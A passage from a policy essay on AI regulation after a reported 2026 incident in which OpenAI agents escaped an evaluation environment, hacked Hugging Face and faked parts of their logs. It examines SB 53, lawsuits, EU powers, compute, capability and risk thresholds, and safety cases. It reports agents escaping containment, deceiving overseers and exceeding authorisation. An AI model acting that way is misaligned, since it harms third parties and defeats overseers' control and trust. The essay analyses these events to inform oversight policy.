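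One could argue that SB 53 required a report, because it also covers deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. According to Mission Local, deception during an evaluation doesn't count, but OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. And hundreds of agents attacking another company is at least some evidence of a greater risk. The state didn't accept this argument, or perhaps didn't consider it. Its emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

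Most of what the public knows therefore comes from what OpenAI chose to publish and from the outside reviewers it chose to let in. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were or how well it responded. They could describe in detail what the agents did, but a regulator would need to know about the safeguards and the response to decide whether OpenAI had been careful.

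State attorneys general then demanded information under much older laws. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records and said the company might have broken consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General's Office said the attorneys general considered OpenAI an imminent risk to their states because it was unable or unwilling to make its products safe.

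California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta argues that this was a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, which he calls one of "80 known incidents". He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had investigated the incident openly.

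Neither of those legal grounds depends on how much compute OpenAI used. Bonta could have brought the same claims over a model trained with 10^22 operations if it had done the same thing. He also already had leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Politico report, says that he had approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Because the committee is part of OpenAI, its reviews are another case of the company assessing its own models.

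The attack exposed the gap in SB 53, and OpenAI itself now wants to close it. In August the company asked California to require that models be monitored during training and evaluation to catch serious incidents, such as bypassing a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September the governor gave state agencies until 16 November to make recommendations on reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", outside evaluators and a requirement for a way to shut models down.

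*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. California trusts companies to design their own risk management, and officials check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues don't think the law should be final, and they want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Given the purpose they describe, the missing incident report is a more serious failure than the missing safety limit, which SB 53 was never supposed to set.

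### Whether anyone could have failed the models beforehand

A trigger is supposed to give officials a reason to look at a company, and there is a good case that Europe's did. In May the Commission had to wait for offers of access, but by the end of August it could demand answers, partly because of the systemic-risk category. Article 91 lets the Commission request whatever it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Only Article 55 covers security and the testing of dangerous abilities, and it applies only to models in the systemic-risk category.

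However, the requests came 51 days after the attack began on 9 July, and the specific questions about the incidents came after 120 days. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained in July that Europe's response had been "silence". Some of the delay was bad luck, since the attack happened less than a month before the Commission gained its powers. But even questions sent on 10 July would have come after the attack began.

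If the Commission had gained its powers in May and sent an official to OpenAI in June, she might have seen the irregular activity that OpenAI had already detected and pressed the company to stop testing until it understood the cause. That could have prevented the attack, and it is the best argument for giving officials early access even without a standard. But if OpenAI had answered that the activity was minor and its test environment secure, she would have had no published limit to hold it to. Article 55 doesn't specify how good at hacking a model may be, or how securely a company must contain it during a test. Under the EU's code, OpenAI would have set the limit itself. She could have argued that its safeguards were not "appropriate", but that dispute might still have been unresolved in July.

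Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. He may be right about reporting, and the bill's yearly audits might have revealed weak controls. But its ban on unreasonable risk would not have stopped the tests, because the ban did not apply to training and evaluation. That exception was sensible, since a developer can't find out how dangerous a model is without testing it.

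OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability, as regulators want developers to do, and the harm came from how it ran the test. A pass mark for finished models would not have helped much, because these models were still being tested. A standard for the test environment might have. Similarly, a carmaker doesn't have to prove that a car is safe before crash-testing it, but the test hall has to contain the crash. A standard for the environment could also be easier to write, because an inspector can try to break out of the environment without deciding how much hacking ability is too much.

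None of the compute-based laws in force in July contained such a standard. The White House accord of September includes a promise to keep models from hacking into other systems but doesn't say how to check in advance that a company will succeed. In its reply to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI offered to help develop "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

Virkkunen told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That approach lets the company decide whether its system is dangerous. It also would not have stopped OpenAI from using the internal research model with the broadest role in the attack, because that model was not on the market.

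## Compute as a first filter: what has to come after it

Many objections to compute thresholds are weaker if the thresholds are used only to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler defend them for this purpose, and think compute generally should not determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two kinds of threshold that could come next, one based on what a model can do and the other on how much harm it is likely to cause. If these later thresholds can be used to distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones, critics who raise those objections are faulting the first step of a sound procedure for not being the whole procedure.

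### Three thresholds and their functions

Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk, it should trigger only duties that cost developers little or are easy to reverse. For example, a developer might have to guard a large model's weights closely at first, but could then relax its security if tests showed that the model could do little harm.

Heim and Koessler would keep compute out of most AI law. A hiring tool of any size can discriminate, and a small model can infringe copyright just as a large one can. They also would not make liability for negligence or crime depend on compute.

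Koessler and colleagues give each threshold a separate function:

| Threshold | What it measures | What should follow above it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Scrutiny, oversight and some precautions |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | More safeguards before the developer proceeds, or a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Ideally, a decision on whether more safeguards are necessary |

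A capability threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, such as how much a model may raise the yearly probability of a chemical attack. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

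### One model's route through them

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the EU's threshold, so the company has to test the model, but exceeding the threshold does not show whether the model is dangerous.

A rival that built an equally capable model with 4 × 10^24 operations would avoid this stage. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for better post-training by adding a safety buffer of about a factor of ten. That would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24, which would have covered DeepSeek's V3. They doubt, though, that post-training would let a model skip several generations of compute growth.

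The company's capability threshold for cyberattacks is the ability to break into a simulated power grid without human help. Its testers run 300 attempts and the model succeeds in six, or 2%. The model has crossed the threshold, so the company must add safeguards before release. The company trains the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and monitors how customers use it for signs of an attack.

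The company also has a risk threshold. Over the next 12 months, the model may not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing at least $1 billion in damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. The company's experts expect 20 criminal groups to try an attack with the model's help, once each. They think that 10% of the groups will get past the safeguards, that 2% of those will succeed because of the model, and that half of the successful attacks will do $1 billion in damage:

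20 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02

The model therefore adds about two percentage points, 20 times the limit. If the company improves its safeguards until only 0.5% of the groups get past them, the increase falls to 0.1 points and the company can release the model.

The same calculation can set a capability threshold. If the safeguards still let 10% of the groups through, the model would stay within the limit only if its success rate were 0.1% or less. Koessler and colleagues call such a calculation a risk model, meaning a description of how an ability could lead to harm. They observed in 2024 that AI companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that was, which can make a capability threshold too strict.

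The three stages together have the form of a safety standard. The model was tested against a limit fixed in advance, and it failed with the weaker safeguards and passed with the stronger ones. But the result depends on the numbers the company put into the calculation.

### Where a judgement of safety enters

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. One successful break-in proves that the model can do it. Suppose instead that the testers had made 60 attempts and all had failed. The highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

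(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

This gives a p of about 4.9%, so the testers could not rule out the 2% success rate in the example. They would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate above 0.1%.

If the true success rate were one in a thousand, 60 attempts would have a 94% chance of all failing, but criminals who made 5,000 attempts in total would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

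Even 3,000 failed attempts would provide little evidence about attackers with better tools or cleverer prompts. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no small team can draw out a model's full capabilities the way internet users will after release. It recommends setting thresholds low enough to allow for capabilities that others will find later.

A company can also act before it confirms that a model has an ability. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model "may" meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company applied its strictest controls to Astra without waiting for proof. That is sensible when a test cannot show that an ability is absent, but the company then has to decide how strong its suspicion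 must be before it acts.

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, somebody has to decide which safeguards are enough. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model with Critical capability, the same condition applies during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In the example, safeguards that stopped 90% of the criminal groups might well have looked sufficient. The company could tell they were 20 times too weak only because it had also set a limit on risk.

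That limit is useful only if the risk estimate is roughly right. Suppose a second team of experts expects five groups rather than 20 to try an attack. It thinks 2% will get past the original safeguards, 0.5% of those will succeed against a real grid, and a fifth of the successful attacks will do $1 billion in damage. Multiplying these gives 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. Each of the second team's four inputs is within a factor of five of the first team's, but its final estimate is 200 times lower. The first team would forbid the release, and the second would allow it with no further safeguards.

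Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "ideal, though immature" for deciding when a company needs more safeguards. There are few past incidents to learn from, so experts have to rely on models and judgement. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer lower risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps in the risk calculation, so that nobody can control the final figure. This would make manipulation harder, but two honest teams could still produce estimates that differ by a factor of 200.

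The limit is a value judgement. Other industries have made such judgements, often precisely. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 30 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 33 years. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries use a pair of limits like this and require companies to reduce risks that fall between them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

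These figures vary widely by industry and country. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from someone else. Copying is harder for AI because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

How strict an agreed number is depends on what it covers and on the baseline. A company that allowed 0.1 percentage points of added risk for each of ten kinds of attack could add a full percentage point in total. If every developer compares its model with a world in which its rivals have already released something as dangerous, each can claim to add almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might then behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

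Their best argument for setting limits anyway is that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, usually without saying how much. An explicit limit would let other people object to it. The proponents think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set one, which seems right, since the people who would be harmed have no vote on a company's safety committee. But until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds only to inform decisions, alongside other considerations, so the safety standard in this stage would not yet be strictly enforced.

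### Making the developer argue the case

Some industries put the burden of proof on the company through a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company has to give reasons and evidence, so a tester's failure to find a problem isn't enough alone.

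In the power-grid example, the main claim would be that the model adds no more than 0.1 percentage points of risk. The company would support it with narrower claims, such as that at most 0.5% of criminal groups can get past the safeguards, and would cite tests for each. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step. If the 0.5% figure came from a test in which 50 hired hackers all failed, the reviewer could point out that the true success rate could still be almost 6%.

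A safety case makes disagreements easier to find, but the reviewer still needs to know how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves "unacceptable" to be defined elsewhere. A British nuclear inspector can compare an operator's argument with the two published limits, but an AI regulator who received a safety case today would have no such figures.

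On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

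The proposal covers alignment (how the company trains the model to behave), containment (keeping it inside its test environment) and monitoring (watching what it does). It applies to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That scope fits the July attack, which happened during an evaluation, but it leaves out the decision to release a finished model.

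Another team member would write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the team running the training would have to answer it, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

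These are real checks, especially the written dissent, because the people who build a model are badly placed to see what they have missed. But the executives with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model, and how strictly the veto is applied depends on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the full list would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

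OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At each stage, the company decides whether its combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the system that contains them. This comes close to the test of the environment that was missing in July. An escape is a clear failure, but a week without one is weak evidence of security, for the same reason that the 60 failed attempts on the power grid were weak evidence.

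OpenAI has also shown that a developer can reject its own model. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond what a user had authorised. The decision was probably right, and it meant giving up a product. But because OpenAI based it on a comparison with the previous model, an outsider cannot tell how much deception would have been acceptable, or whether another laboratory would have released the same model.

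OpenAI has since proposed shared limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to exceed a set level of capability. OpenAI would measure that level mainly by perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

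perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The plan therefore replaces compute with loss, which is one step closer to risk in Heim and Koessler's chain of correlations. A limit on loss would have been a more sensible test for V3 than a count of operations, because it accounts for efficient training.

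It would be much less useful for models such as R1, whose gains came from learning to reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses such improvements and is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, whereas compute is easier to check.

For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. This is more specific than "sufficiently minimized", and a tester could measure it by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors caught it. The plan does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body might eventually supply common figures.

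### Screening thresholds in other fields

Heim and Koessler defend the compute filter partly by pointing to similar thresholds elsewhere, such as those the US Environmental Protection Agency uses to screen contaminated sites for ecological risks. The agency also screens for risks to human health, and the later stage of that process has a published limit. The federal rules for the most polluted sites are generally meant to keep a person's extra lifetime risk of cancer between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

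Passing the screening level doesn't by itself decide whether a clean-up is justified. An assessor estimates how much of the chemical people near the site take in and multiplies it by the chemical's potency. If the intake is 0.00002 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the potency is 1.5 per milligram per kilogram a day, the extra lifetime risk is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, which is within the range. Ten times the intake would give 3 in 10,000, which would normally justify a clean-up.

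Heim and Koessler want this arrangement for AI, with a crude filter followed by a proper assessment. It also weakens the argument that risk estimates have to be precise before anybody can set a limit, because potency figures often come from experiments on animals given very high doses, and regulators allow for the uncertainty with cautious assumptions. But a toxicologist can at least give rats a measured dose and count the tumours, while nobody has a comparable way to measure how many more cyberattacks result when a model scores ten points higher on a hacking test.

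The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer match for today's AI laws. A platform above its threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, must assess its own risks every year, take reasonable and effective measures against them, and pay for an independent audit. The Act doesn't set a standard that the results must meet. Heim and Koessler also mention the EU's data-protection law, which requires an impact assessment from organisations that process certain data "on a large scale" and lets member states set different figures for "large scale".

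So the AI Act's design is ordinary by European standards, which is some defence of it. However, much of the harm a platform does is public, so researchers can count false posts about an election and compare them with what the platform claimed in its assessment. An AI company runs its most dangerous tests on its own servers, and outsiders mostly learn about them only if the company tells them or something escapes.

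In export controls on computers, a threshold has much greater legal effect. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer that could perform more than 7 billion theoretical operations per second, though officials still judged the buyer and the intended use. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and by 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190 billion. In 2006 it replaced the measure itself.

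US export controls on AI chips have had a similar history. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and connection speed. Nvidia then made the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, with connections slow enough to comply. A year later the government rewrote the test so that the H800 needed an export licence too.

A company has a strong reason to keep a product under a threshold that decides whether it can make a sale. It has less reason to do so if crossing the threshold leads only to an examination, which supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute should trigger light duties. The export thresholds also needed constant revision because computers kept improving. A compute threshold has the same problem, unlike a threshold for arsenic spills, because arsenic's toxicity doesn't change over time.

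### Planning where nobody can yet set the limit

The strongest objection to the first-filter argument is that it only moves the safety question to somebody else. The law leaves the question to evaluators and companies, who leave it to executives with no agreed limit to apply. The best reply is that governments often delegate such questions deliberately, sometimes with good results.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways to regulate a company. A government can prescribe equipment or procedures, such as a particular chimney filter. It can require a result, such as keeping pollution below a set limit, and let the company choose how to achieve it. Or it can require the company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer call this last approach management-based regulation, and argue that it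 can work well when companies differ greatly and regulators struggle to measure the results that matter.

Both conditions hold for advanced AI. Laboratories use different training methods and safeguards, so a detailed rule written for one could be useless for another. Regulators also can't judge a company by how many catastrophes it has caused, because they want to prevent any from happening. The company knows more about its models than any official does, which is another reason Coglianese and Lazer give for leaving the planning to companies.

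Under American law on chemical accidents, the quantity of a chemical that a company uses determines whether it must plan for accidents, much as the quantity of compute does under the AI Act and SB 53. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, Congress told the Labor Department to list dangerous chemicals and write management rules for companies that used more than a specified amount of them. The resulting 1992 regulation requires these companies to analyse what could go wrong, develop procedures to reduce the risk, and make sure that staff follow them.

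This approach has been most successful in food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their process where they could control contamination. Each plant sets a limit for each point, checks that the limit is met and corrects any breach. For example, a plant that cooks chicken might choose a minimum temperature and a way of checking it. The government doesn't approve these plans in advance, but inspectors can read the records, take their own samples and act against a company that ships contaminated food.

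In the first years of the new system, the share of raw chickens that tested positive for salmonella fell from about 20% to about 10%. The drop can't all be attributed to the planning, because the department introduced its own maximum salmonella rates at the same time and tested plants against them. A company whose plan looked excellent could therefore still fail if too many of its chickens tested positive.

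The chemical rules have a worse record in some of the most important cases. BP's refinery in Texas City was subject to the 1992 regulation when an explosion killed 15 workers there in March 2005. Investigators found badly maintained equipment and procedures that staff did not follow, and federal inspectors had rarely carried out the thorough inspections that might have found these problems. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing another 15 people. The regulation's trigger did not cover ammonium nitrate because the chemical was not on its list, just as the EU's compute threshold did not cover V3.

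The results in environmental policy are also mixed. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more attention because they can do some good. But they think the benefits are unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" for governments to depend mainly on such strategies.

These cases only partly support the reply to the charge of relocation. It is reasonable to make companies plan when nobody can specify a safe outcome. But the approach is much more convincing when somebody outside the company can check the results, as inspectors do when they test chickens for salmonella, or can at least inspect the company often enough to see whether it follows its plan. AI regulators can do little of either so far. From 2028, the Illinois audit will help show whether companies follow their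 plans, but it will not measure results as salmonella testing does.

Near misses are the most promising substitute. A refinery has many small leaks for every explosion, and an inspector can count the leaks. An AI company can count the times its agents tried to leave a test environment, got past one layer of security or hid what they were doing. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses to improve risk estimates. Thezvi would count an attempted breach as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up.

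OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do during training, which would preserve much of the data needed to count blocked escapes. If a law required every large developer to report blocked escapes in the same way, officials could see whether the rate was rising from one model to the next, and which company's containment failed most often. They could also better estimate the figures that the two teams of experts had to guess. SB 53 does not require such a count, and California did not treat even the successful break-in at Hugging Face as reportable.
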